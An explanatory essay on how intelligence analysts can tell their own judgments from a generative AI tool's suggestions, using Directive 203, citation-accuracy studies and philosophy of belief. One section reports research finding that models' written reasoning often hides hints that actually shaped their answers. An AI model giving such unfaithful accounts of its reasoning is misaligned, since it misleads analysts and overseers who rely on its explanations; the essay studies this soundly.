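# Telling an analyst's own judgment from a generative AI tool's suggestions

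## What an analyst's judgment is, and where the tool enters it

An analyst draws conclusions from incomplete evidence, and defends them, for someone else who has to decide. Intelligence officers do this for governments, equity researchers for investors and consultants for companies. Many of them now work with a generative AI tool, usually a large language model, which writes text in response to a request. Such a tool can summarise a file, propose an explanation of what is in it and estimate how likely the explanation is. A "suggestion" here means any characterisation, hypothesis, inference or estimate that a tool offers. When an analyst reaches a conclusion after reading a tool's suggestions, it can be hard for anyone, including the analyst, to tell how much of the conclusion is the analyst's own.

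McMahon (2024), a senior analyst in the US government, raised this difficulty for US intelligence in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, which he wrote during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. Intelligence analysis makes a good main case because it has written rules about what a judgment is and how an analyst should present one.

### What intelligence analysts do

*AI and Expertise*, written by a serving counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles, so both delegate observation and "sense-making" to an intelligence service. Case officers recruit sources, satellites photograph missile sites, and other collectors intercept communications. Analysts then work out what the resulting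 reports mean.

The agencies call the readers of this work customers. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, those named in US law are the president, Congress, the heads of executive departments and senior military commanders. Analysts are meant to reduce these readers' uncertainty in time for a decision, but not to recommend policy. Sherman Kent, the Yale historian who helped found the profession at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), defined intelligence as knowledge for the purpose of action. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* notes that he thought an assessment useless if it was inaccurate, incomplete, late or not clearly relevant to a decision or a threat.

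A customer can seldom check the evidence. The president, for example, has not met the source and will not read the intercepts. He depends on the analyst to tell him what the sources reported and what it means. If the analyst does not separate the two, the president cannot tell which he is relying on.

### Directive 203

In 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and it was badly wrong. Two years later, after that failure and the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. The Act also required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, drawn from all available sources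 and consistent with "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft" (ODNI's quotation from the statute), meaning the working methods of analysis. ODNI set out the standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015 as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, applies to every analytic product of the US intelligence agencies, and the agencies use it to train analysts and to grade their reports. Four of its five main standards repeat the aims of the Act. The fifth consists of nine tradecraft standards, under which a report should:

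- describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
- express and explain the uncertainty of its main judgments
- distinguish the underlying information from the analysts' assumptions and judgments
- consider alternative explanations
- be relevant to the customer and address implications
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how its judgments have changed, or that they have not
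- make accurate judgments
- use visual material where it helps

The third standard matters most here. ODNI defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". The directive doesn't define information, but in practice it means what sources report before anyone interprets it. A judgment therefore always contains something no source reported, because the analyst has added reasoning and usually an assumption or two. The standard permits this, and under the eighth, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. But under the third, they must make clear to readers which parts come from the sources and which they have added. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information.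 They should also explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption proves false and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds.

An example adapted from one of McMahon's illustrates the distinctions. A surveillance team is following a man under investigation for espionage. The team reports that he drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then stopped at the side of the road. Those three observations are information, but "He was checking for surveillance" is a judgment. An analyst inferred it from the way he drove, since a driver who does these things can watch his mirror to see whether anyone does the same.

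The inference needs at least two assumptions. One is that people who drive like this are usually trying to expose a follower, and are not drunk, lost or late. An analyst could support that with a reference work on counter-surveillance, but evidence that the man drives this way every morning could weaken it. The other assumption is that the suspect was driving, which seems so natural that an analyst might never write it down. McMahon imagines a further surveillance report establishing that someone else was driving. Every observation in the first report would still be true, but together they would no longer support the judgment about the suspect.

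The directive also governs how strongly an analyst may state a judgment. Under its second tradecraft standard, terms of likelihood stand for ranges of probability. "Likely" and "probably" both mean 55 to 80 per cent, so an analyst who writes "he was probably checking for surveillance" is giving a probability in that range. Confidence is separate and describes how well supported the judgment is, based on the amount and quality of the sources, the soundness of the logic and the analyst's understanding of the subject. The directive prohibits stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

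ODNI has changed little in Directive 203 since 2015. A technical amendment, which McMahon dates to 21 December 2022, concerned the office's ombudsman for analytic objectivity. Another amendment, apparently later but undated in the published copy, requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. Neither changes the definitions, and the directive doesn't mention AI. In April 2026, ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 203, along with a separate Directive 505 on artificial intelligence. A notice on the list said that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The list doesn't include amendment dates, so the text may have changed more recently.

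### How a tool produces an answer, and where analysts use one

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, that computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers set the numbers by training the network, first to give a higher probability to whatever actually came next in an enormous body of writing, and then on answers that people or automatic checks have rated. Many recent models use the same procedure to produce a long passage of working before the answer.

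In an analyst's tool, the starting text usually contains the analyst's request and documents retrieved by a search step. Suppose the surveillance report is one of them. The model may write "the subject ran red lights", which repeats the report, and continue with "to see whether anyone was following", which is in none of the documents. The model generates both halves of the sentence in the same way and doesn't automatically mark the second as an inference. The analyst can instruct the tool to label its inferences, but the model generates those labels in the same way as the rest of the text.

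Some uses of these tools affect an analyst's judgment only indirectly. According to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate from more than 90 languages, so that its analysts need to look at only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The same piece describes OSIRIS, a CIA system that uses language models to summarise open-source material and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot. Such search and translation mostly determine what analysts read, though that already has some influence on what they conclude.

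A summary comes closer to judgment. In the surveillance case, it might keep the three observations or replace them with a statement that the subject drove "evasively", McMahon's example of a loaded word. Framing comes earlier in the work and is harder to notice. An analyst who asks the tool which questions the file raises may get back "Whom was he on his way to meet?", and will then look for different evidence from a colleague who began by asking whether the man was sober. Tools can also supply hypotheses, which analysts have reason to request because Directive 203's fourth tradecraft standard requires plausible alternatives. An analyst can also ask for the conclusion itself. McMahon's sample prompt for the surveillance case includes instructions to "provide your judgment as to what the subject's activity means" in an espionage investigation, and to keep information, assumptions and judgments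 apart in the reply. If the tool followed these instructions perfectly, the analyst would receive a finished judgment in the form that the third standard prescribes.

The CIA plans to build this kind of help into its analysts' ordinary software. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported on a speech of 9 April 2026 in which Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, described the plan. AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would sort incoming material and flag trends for people to review. They would also help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. But he expected the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents. He also disclosed that the CIA had already used AI to generate an intelligence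 report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gave his timetable for the coworkers as two years.

Ellis's assurance is hard to reconcile with the list of duties. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, usually placed at the beginning, and whoever drafts one has to choose a claim and a word to express its likelihood. The tool is only helping with the prose if the analyst has already chosen both; otherwise, it has done some of the thinking too. The reported remarks don't indicate which the agency expects, and on a busy day the same analyst could easily work either way with the same software.

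News since April has not settled the point. In a speech on 30 June, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), CIA Director John Ratcliffe promised faster adoption of AI and said that "only people can decide which path to follow", but he did not mention the coworkers. Insurance Journal (2026) noted in its report of the speech that President Trump's memorandum on AI for the defence and national security agencies did not directly specify how much human involvement using such tools would require. In mid-September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency were making changes to support the rapid adoption of AI.

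### One standard, two possible judges

Analysts have used databases and data-processing software for decades, and McMahon does not think these tools called for new rules. He thinks generative AI is different because it can do an analyst's essential job, which is to offer assessments that go beyond what is known. He expects that "what a generative AI tool suggests and what an analyst ultimately thinks" may become increasingly hard to separate.

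Directive 203 offers some help. McMahon notes that the first tradecraft standard, on describing methods, is broad enough to cover a note that an analyst used AI, although analysts will not always know that a tool contributed to the findings they started from. He also cites the main standard on objectivity, which requires analysts to be alert to the influence of "existing analytic positions or judgments". ODNI wrote that with earlier reports in mind, but McMahon thinks a fair reading would extend it to other influences. Both provisions require the analyst to be aware of an influence but don't provide a way to find out what it was.

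Analysts have always drawn on other people's ideas in reaching their conclusions. McMahon cites Thomas Fingar, who was responsible for developing the directive, on how collaborative the work is, with analysts arguing over a question and often coming to agree. When they don't agree, the seventh tradecraft standard applies, under which significant differences, such as those between two agencies, should be reported to the customer. But the standard doesn't help when an analyst finds a tool's suggestion convincing, because there is no disagreement to report.

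The third standard cannot fill the gap, because it separates evidence from judgment and assumes that the judgments are the "analysts'" own. Suppose one analyst reads the surveillance report, weighs drink and bad navigation as explanations, and writes that the man was probably checking for surveillance. A second analyst asks a tool what the report means, reads the same sentence in its answer, agrees with it and pastes it in. Both have complied with the standard, because both marked the sentence as a judgment and set it apart from the three observations.

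## What it means for a tool to go beyond the evidence

A statement goes beyond the evidence if every report in the file could be accurate and the statement still false. McMahon doesn't define what it means for an analyst or a tool to offer insights "beyond what's known", but this test captures most of the meaning.

### Seven grades of output

The table grades seven sentences that a tool might write about the suspect's drive.

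| Grade | What the tool writes | Support in the file | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | "The team reported that he drove through red lights." | The surveillance report | Nothing |
| Summary | "He committed several traffic offences and then pulled over." | All three observations | Some knowledge of traffic law, and a choice of what to leave out |
| Characterisation | "He drove evasively." | The observations, but not the motive that the word implies | The motive |
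| Inference | "He was checking for surveillance." | The observations, if people who drive like this are usually trying to expose a follower | That assumption, learned from training text about espionage |
| Hypothesis | "He may have been on his way to meet a foreign officer." | The observations allow it without favouring it | An explanation to test, modelled on other cases |
| Forecast | "He will probably try again within a week." | At most, the inference about surveillance | An expectation about how such people behave, and a probability |
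| Invention | "He looked in his mirror four times." | Nothing | A detail that suits the story |

Only retrieval and summary stay within the file, and the summary barely does, because it drops the words "the team reported" and a reader can no longer see that the claim depends on the team having identified the driver correctly. Characterisation is harder to spot than inference because it is worded as a description. "Evasively" is an inference, but no "probably" or "because" alerts the reader to it. A hypothesis claims less than an inference does, only that the evidence permits an explanation, so an analyst can reasonably ask for hypotheses that the file barely supports. An invention such as "he looked in his mirror four times" reads like an observation, and only someone who opens the surveillance report will discover that the team recorded no such thing. Researchers call this hallucination,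 though many use the word for any unsupported statement, which would include "evasively".

Much of what a model adds from training is true and useful, and an analyst who knows nothing about counter-surveillance may want it. Training also has a large influence on the answer. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) estimated how much models relied on their training when a prompt also contained claims from a user and a document. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, training accounted for an average of 44.3 per cent of the influence on whether the model answered correctly.

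In one test with newsroom tasks, tools went beyond their documents mainly in how they characterised the material. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States and asked questions that a reporter might ask. One of the three researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12. The rate was 40 per cent for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often they added a description with no basis in the text, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", or restated a senator's opinion as a fact about TikTok. An analyst who checked only names and dates would have missed most of these errors. The percentages are rough,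 because the test had few answers and a single annotator, and it used products from mid-2025.

### Where a citation stops

Suppose the tool writes "he went the wrong way down a one-way street to expose anyone following him" and cites the surveillance report. The report supports the sentence only as far as the word "street". The rest states his purpose, which the surveillance team could not observe. An analyst who opens the report and finds the one-way street may wrongly conclude that it supports the whole sentence.

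A second citation, to the kind of reference source on counter-surveillance that McMahon suggests, would help a little. Such a source describes what people do when they are checking for a follower, but the judgment is an inference from the driving to its purpose. That inference also depends on how often people drive like this for other reasons and how often this man checks for followers at all.

The conclusion depends heavily on how often the suspect checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver who is checking drives like this on half of his trips, and a driver who is not checking does so on one trip in a hundred. If the suspect checks on one trip in fifty, then in 5,000 trips he would check on 100 and drive like this on 50 of those. He would also drive like this on 49 of the other 4,900. The chance that he was checking is then 50 in 99, or about even. If he checks on one trip in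 ten, the same calculation gives 250 in 295, or 85 per cent. Directive 203 uses "probably" for a range of 55 to 80 per cent, so the word would be too strong in the first case and too weak in the second, although the observations and both citations would be the same.

### McMahon's criteria

McMahon drew up criteria for a tool whose output would let an analyst meet the third standard. Others had already applied the directive to software. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted all nine tradecraft standards into ratings for AI systems, from "poor" to "excellent". McMahon's list is narrower and describes particular behaviour:

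- **Replicability:** the tool cites its source documents, and the analyst can open them and recreate the finding.
- **Fidelity:** the tool shows what it took directly from a record, for instance with quotation marks.
- **No unprompted characterisation:** the tool can report the red lights without calling the driving evasive.
- **Context for assumptions:** when the tool does characterise, it keeps this apart from the facts and gives the background that led to it.
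- **Consistency:** the tool's assumptions don't contradict one another, and they change when new information undermines them, as when a later report establishes that someone else was driving.

He adds that the tool must keep to the prompt's format and that its judgment must be plausible. In 2024 he thought tools "may well be able to meet these standards". He chose criteria simple enough to test but did not publish a test.

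Replicability requires being able to open a cited document and recreate the finding. Opening the document is easy, but recreating the finding is less certain because, as a US Air Force unit pointed out in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, identical inputs can produce different outputs. Developers can remove much of this variation by making the software always choose the most probable next word. The analyst would then usually get the same answer twice, which helps an auditor but doesn't show that the answer is right.

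### How often the citations hold

The broadest recent measurement is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the accounting firm PwC. The team had 14 models search the web and write cited reports answering 130 research questions, then checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model.

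When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 for two of the models, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained almost as good as before.

The method may exaggerate the problem. A language model judged whether the citations supported the text, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. The team had calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence of interpretation among the facts could count as a failed citation. Other tests have given different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on a 2025 benchmark, citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for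 OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real users' requests, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. No single percentage describes citation accuracy, because the result depends so much on the questions and on what the testers count as a claim.

Knowing where the errors arise is more useful to an analyst. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. Each system divides the work among several AI agents. Some search and take notes, while an "orchestrator" assembles the report. In the three systems' finished reports, citations supported 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 per cent of the sentences that needed them. Hirsch and colleagues then compared samples of each agent's output with the material the agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at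 a time made mistakes in 0.9 per cent of sentences in one system and 14.9 per cent in another. In the third system, AI-Q, an agent that summarised several documents at once made mistakes in 62 per cent of sentences.

Even verbatim extracts failed in about 4 to 6 per cent of cases, because the agent had cut necessary context. So quotation marks, McMahon's example of fidelity, don't guarantee a faithful account. "Mistakes" include missing citations as well as false statements, and the judge was again a language model, which matched human verdicts on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. The systems also used models of different quality for different jobs. Still, the pattern is discouraging for intelligence work, where analysts should, under the directive, combine all available sources.

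Hardly anyone has measured how often generative AI tools go beyond the evidence on intelligence tasks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, more than 20 of which named hallucination as a concern. The reviewers found a measured hallucination rate for only one complete open-source intelligence system. That rate was 4 per cent, under conditions they considered favourable and impossible to reproduce.

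### Whether a tool can label its own contributions

A tool could reliably follow McMahon's sample prompt and keep information, assumptions and judgments apart only if it had some access to where its statements came from.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested, without looking inside the model, whether its answers came from retrieved passages or from its training. They had a model answer a question from the passages, then changed a fact in them, such as a date, and asked again. If the model gave the new date, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the old one, it had answered from training. Across six small open models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers they could classify came from training. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of those answers, although the passages no longer contained the original fact. Software that tests whether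 a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from training.

The rates depended on the size of the change. One model answered from training in 4.6 per cent of cases when the new date was two to five years from the old one, and in 16.3 per cent when the gap exceeded a century. These are small models answering short factual questions, and a person who read the cited passage would have seen the wrong date at once. The experiment is still a fair test of McMahon's consistency criterion, which requires a tool to follow new information. An intelligence file often contains a recent report that contradicts the older public record, and a model that falls back on its training will repeat the old version while citing the new report. The largest Qwen model in the test was more helpful in about a quarter of its records, where it gave the altered date, added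 the date from its training and wrote that the source appeared to be wrong.

A more direct method is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, then asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. In most conditions the answer and the reported source were both as expected in at least 92 per cent of runs. To investigate how the models produced these reports, the researchers swapped the document after the model had answered, and the report stayed the same. When they copied in the internal state that another run had stored while processing the same question and answer, the report switched to match that run every time.

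So a source label can reflect how the model reached its answer, and need not be a guess made afterwards. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such labels are accurate in general, and their task offered two possible sources for a one-word fact. "He was checking for surveillance" depends on both the report and the model's training, so neither label would be right. Labels also can't cover assumptions that the tool never states. If it assumes that the suspect was the driver but doesn't write this down, every label in the answer could be correct while the most important assumption is missing.

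### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

McMahon also wants intelligence tools to follow principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an explanation should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. The reasoning that many models write before an answer may not meet this standard. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines such reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. If the prompt affects the answer directly, the steps may look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it. One check is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

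Another common test plants a misleading hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study by Anthropic of two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which as few as 25 per cent of accounts were faithful for some kinds of hint. It also describes a keyword analysis of open models, in which 87.5 per cent of the preliminary "thinking" passages acknowledged the hint but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. An analyst who reads only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. Keyword counts are crude, though, because a passage can mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it.

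These rates vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and that one comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model trained on many spy stories may not need written reasoning to connect erratic driving with surveillance. If so, its stated reasons are least trustworthy for the kind of quick interpretive step that concerns McMahon.

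An analyst can still assess those reasons as an argument. If the tool cites a manual on counter-surveillance, the analyst can check whether the manual describes such driving. But the analyst can't assume that the tool would have answered differently without the manual.

### Patterns and new knowledge

Some people in the profession doubt that tools produce insight. Debora Pfaff, who teaches research at the National Intelligence University, published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026. She writes that a large language model will explain, if asked, that "it can generate patterns, but it cannot generate new knowledge" (Pfaff, 2026). But she also credits these models with generating hypotheses and calls them co-authors of analytic reasoning, so she doesn't think their output is trivial.

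What a model writes about its own limits is poor evidence for Pfaff's claim. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced what models write about themselves through their training data and successive stages of training. When the researchers removed the formatting that marks a text as a chat with an assistant, most of the trained self-description disappeared, so what a model writes about its limits is largely a product of what its developers trained the assistant to write. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) supports Pfaff better, although it tested a much earlier generation of models. It tested them on the connections that an intelligence analyst looks for. The models summarised well, but repeated attempts failed to get them to speculate properly about links between documents, and one output merged two people because their names were similar.

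Pfaff's claim is false if taken literally, because models solved open mathematical problems in 2026. A correct solution to an open problem is new knowledge in the ordinary sense, since nobody had it before. It is still new if the model only recombined steps from its training data, because mathematicians also build proofs from known steps, and their theorems count as discoveries.

Success in mathematics shows that a model can find consequences that people had missed. It is much weaker evidence that the model is good at what analysts do, which includes choosing between explanations when the evidence permits several. A proof shows that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well, so by the test at the start of this section, even a surprising theorem doesn't go beyond its evidence. The claim "He was checking for surveillance" does go beyond the evidence, because the man may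 have been lost even if the team got every detail right.

A mathematical proof and a judgment about an adversary's intentions also differ in how others can check them. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, and if it is written in a formal language, a computer program can too. The checker must confirm that the stated theorem is the intended one, but doesn't need to trust whoever produced the proof. A judgment about intentions has no complete list of premises to check. The reports are partial, and the adversary may have planted some of them. Events may not settle the matter either, since a government planning an attack can change its mind, perhaps because the intelligence led someone to warn it. An analyst who calls an attack 70 per cent likely may also have been right even if none comes. A long series of forecasts would show whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about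 that often, but many questions about intentions arise only once.

Some judgments are eventually settled. The suspect might confess, or a neighbour might explain that he was rushing to hospital. Until then, a reviewer can examine the sources, assumptions and reasoning but can't confirm the conclusion. Palmieri and colleagues describe a similar gap in cyber security. In one study, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, against an average of 72 per cent for human experts. In another, which copied the stages of real threat analysis, no model characterised complex attackers acceptably.

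### AI-facilitated and AI-generated outputs

In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Ellison (2026) proposes a simpler way to sort tool outputs. "AI-facilitated" outputs come from tasks that analysts could in principle do themselves, such as sorting or translating a large collection of documents. "AI-generated" outputs come from patterns that people would be unlikely to find unaided. Ellison argues that analysts need only modest extra training to evaluate facilitated outputs, because they can do a sample by hand and compare, but that they need much more for generated outputs, including an understanding of the data used to train the tool and whether it resembles the case at hand.

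This advice is sensible for the predictive machine learning that Ellison mainly has in mind. If a program flags one bank account in ten million as suspicious, no analyst can repeat the search, so analysts are right to ask about the training data. Checking a sample also works well for translation, where competent people mostly agree on which results are correct.

The distinction works badly for a language model that drafts judgments. Any analyst could have written that the suspect was checking for surveillance, so the sentence counts as AI-facilitated, the category that needs less scrutiny. Doing the task by hand would only produce a second judgment, and if the two disagreed, neither would show which was right. Ellison acknowledges that the categories are hard to separate because tools often combine them. In a single paragraph, a chatbot may translate an intercept, summarise it and explain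 the speaker's motive, all of which a person could have done. Only the motive goes beyond the evidence, and Ellison's categories don't distinguish it from the translation.

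## Four things "whose conclusion is it?" can mean

An analyst who reads a chatbot's account of a speaker's motive may believe it without checking or look for evidence of her own. Either way, her name goes on the report. The question "whose conclusion is it?" may then have several correct answers, because it can mean four different things.

| Notion | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
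| Origin | Who or what first produced the conclusion? | A dated record of what the analyst and the tool each wrote |
| Influence | How far does the conclusion differ from the one the analyst would have reached without the tool? | The conclusion she would have reached without it, which nobody can observe |
| Basis | For what reasons does the analyst actually hold the conclusion now? | Whether she would keep it if those reasons failed |
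| Endorsement | Who has adopted the conclusion and put their name to it? | The signature |

Suppose the tool writes "he was probably checking for surveillance" at nine o'clock, before the analyst has opened the file. She reads the surveillance report at ten and would have written the same words unaided. The tool is the origin of the sentence but has had no influence on her judgment. On another day she thinks of the explanation herself and gives it a 30 per cent chance, then raises her estimate to 60 per cent after reading the tool's argument for it. In the vocabulary of Directive 203, her judgment has gone from "unlikely" to "likely", so the tool has had a large influence even though the explanation was hers.

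The basis for a conclusion can change after the other answers are fixed. An analyst might at first accept the explanation because the tool gave it. Then a colleague finds records of the man's earlier trips, and the analyst would now stand by the judgment even if she learned that the tool's answer had been a fluke. The tool still produced the idea, but she has different reasons for believing it.

An analyst may endorse a conclusion without believing it, as when they sign a joint assessment while privately doubting one of its judgments. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this attitude acceptance, meaning a policy of using a claim as a premise whether or not one feels it to be true. Moral and legal responsibility for a conclusion is distinct from endorsement, though it usually starts there.

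### Discovery and justification

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, separated the source of an idea from its support in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He contrasted the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way he presents it to the public, and called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He left discovery to psychologists and thought philosophers should study justification. The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who recalled in 1890 that the ring structure of benzene had come to him as he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves.

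A tool's answer can play the same role as the snake. If the analyst goes on to argue from the surveillance report and the man's earlier trips, a reviewer can assess that argument without knowing that a chatbot prompted it. Origin therefore belongs to discovery. Basis, however, differs slightly from what Reichenbach meant by justification. He meant a "rational reconstruction", a tidied-up argument that can be sound even if nobody ever thought it through in that form. Basis is a fact about what actually keeps a particular analyst believing the conclusion.

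Discovery and justification also overlap more in analysis than Reichenbach's examples suggest. An analyst defends an explanation partly by arguing that it is better than the alternatives, which Directive 203 requires her to consider. If the tool drew up the list of alternatives and left out sudden illness, her report may rule out drink and bad navigation, so that counter-surveillance appears to be the only explanation left. The omission occurred during discovery, but it weakens her justification.

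### Holding a belief for a reason

In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. A person can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. For example, two analysts might both have read the records of the man's earlier trips and both believe that he was checking for surveillance. Ruth believes it because of the records, while Tom believes it because the tool said so and has never connected the records with the question. Philosophers would say that both have propositional justification, since the records support the belief, but that only Ruth has doxastic justification from the records, since she holds the belief because of them.

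Tom isn't necessarily being careless. If the tool has been reliable on similar questions, its output is some reason to believe the claim, just as a competent translator's word would be. But Tom's report will probably cite the records, because reports are expected to, and readers would then be mistaken about why he believes the claim.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason someone's basis for a belief. On causal accounts, the reason has to produce or sustain the belief. These accounts need a restriction, because a reason can cause a belief by accident. Reading the travel records might make an analyst so nervous about spies that she thinks every suspect is watching his mirror, but she wouldn't have inferred this from the records. On rival accounts, it depends on whether the person recognises the reason as good support.

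Keith Lehrer devised a case in 1971 to challenge the causal view. Tarot cards convince a lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but valid argument for the same conclusion. The crime is so horrible that nobody else can accept the argument, and he can do so only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows from the evidence that his client is innocent, even though the cards sustain the belief, but many causal theorists deny this.

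An analyst who takes an idea from a tool and then builds an impressive case for it may be in the lawyer's position. One check is to ask what she would do if the travel records described a different car. If she would drop the judgment, the records are part of her basis for it. If she would keep it and look for other support, she is probably relying on something else, perhaps the tool's answer. Directive 203 encourages analysts to name the signs that would change their minds, so a report may contain a partial answer. The check fails when she has two sufficient reasons, because she would keep the belief after losing either one. It also depends on her predicting her own reaction correctly.

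### Measuring influence

Psychologists who study advice often measure influence by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the analyst starts at 30 per cent, the tool's estimate is 80 and she ends at 60, the weight is (60 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if she overshoots it.

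The formula needs a first estimate, recorded before the analyst consulted the tool. Without one, an observer who knows only that the tool's estimate was 80 per cent and the analyst's final estimate was 60 can't compute the weight. It would be 0.71 if she started at 10 per cent and 0.2 if she started at 55. An analyst who asks the tool before she has thought about the question may have no first estimate to record. The formula also fails when the advice matches the first estimate, because it divides by zero, even though the tool's agreement can make an analyst much more confident.

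Even an analyst's recorded first estimate is only a stand-in for the conclusion she would have reached without the tool. Suppose she moves from 30 to 60 per cent after using the tool, but rereading the file would have taken her to 45 per cent anyway. The tool's influence is then 15 points, not 30. Experimenters can allow for this by having a second group reconsider without advice, but the comparison gives an average effect, not the effect on one analyst in one case.

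The weight of advice also doesn't show the size of the change, since moving from 30 to 36 per cent on advice of 40 gives the same 0.6. It depends on the scale too. An analyst who goes from 50 to 90 per cent after seeing a tool's estimate of 99 has a weight of 0.82 in percentage points. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds instead. On that scale, the step from 90 to 99 per cent is larger than the step from 50 to 90, and her weight is 0.48. This arithmetic doesn't apply if the tool changed which explanation she considered rather than how likely she thought it was.

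### When the conclusion would have happened anyway

A common test for a cause is to ask whether the result would have happened without it. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. For example, the analyst might work out that the man was checking for surveillance, and the tool might then offer the same conclusion, which she would have accepted if she had had none of her own. She would have reached the conclusion without either the tool or her own reasoning, as long as she had the other, so by this test neither made any difference. The definition of influence in the table has the same weakness, since it depends on a difference between her conclusion and the one she would have reached without the tool, and here the two are the same.

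Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a graded measure of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. When the analyst's reasoning and the tool's answer are each sufficient for the conclusion, removing her reasoning would make the conclusion depend on the tool, so k is 1 and the tool's degree of responsibility is one half. The same calculation gives her reasoning one half.

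The results differ when the conclusion needs both the tool's suggestion and her own research. Suppose she would never have thought of counter-surveillance without the tool, but would have dismissed the idea without the travel records she found. If either were missing, she would not have reached the conclusion, so k is 0 for both and each gets a degree of 1.

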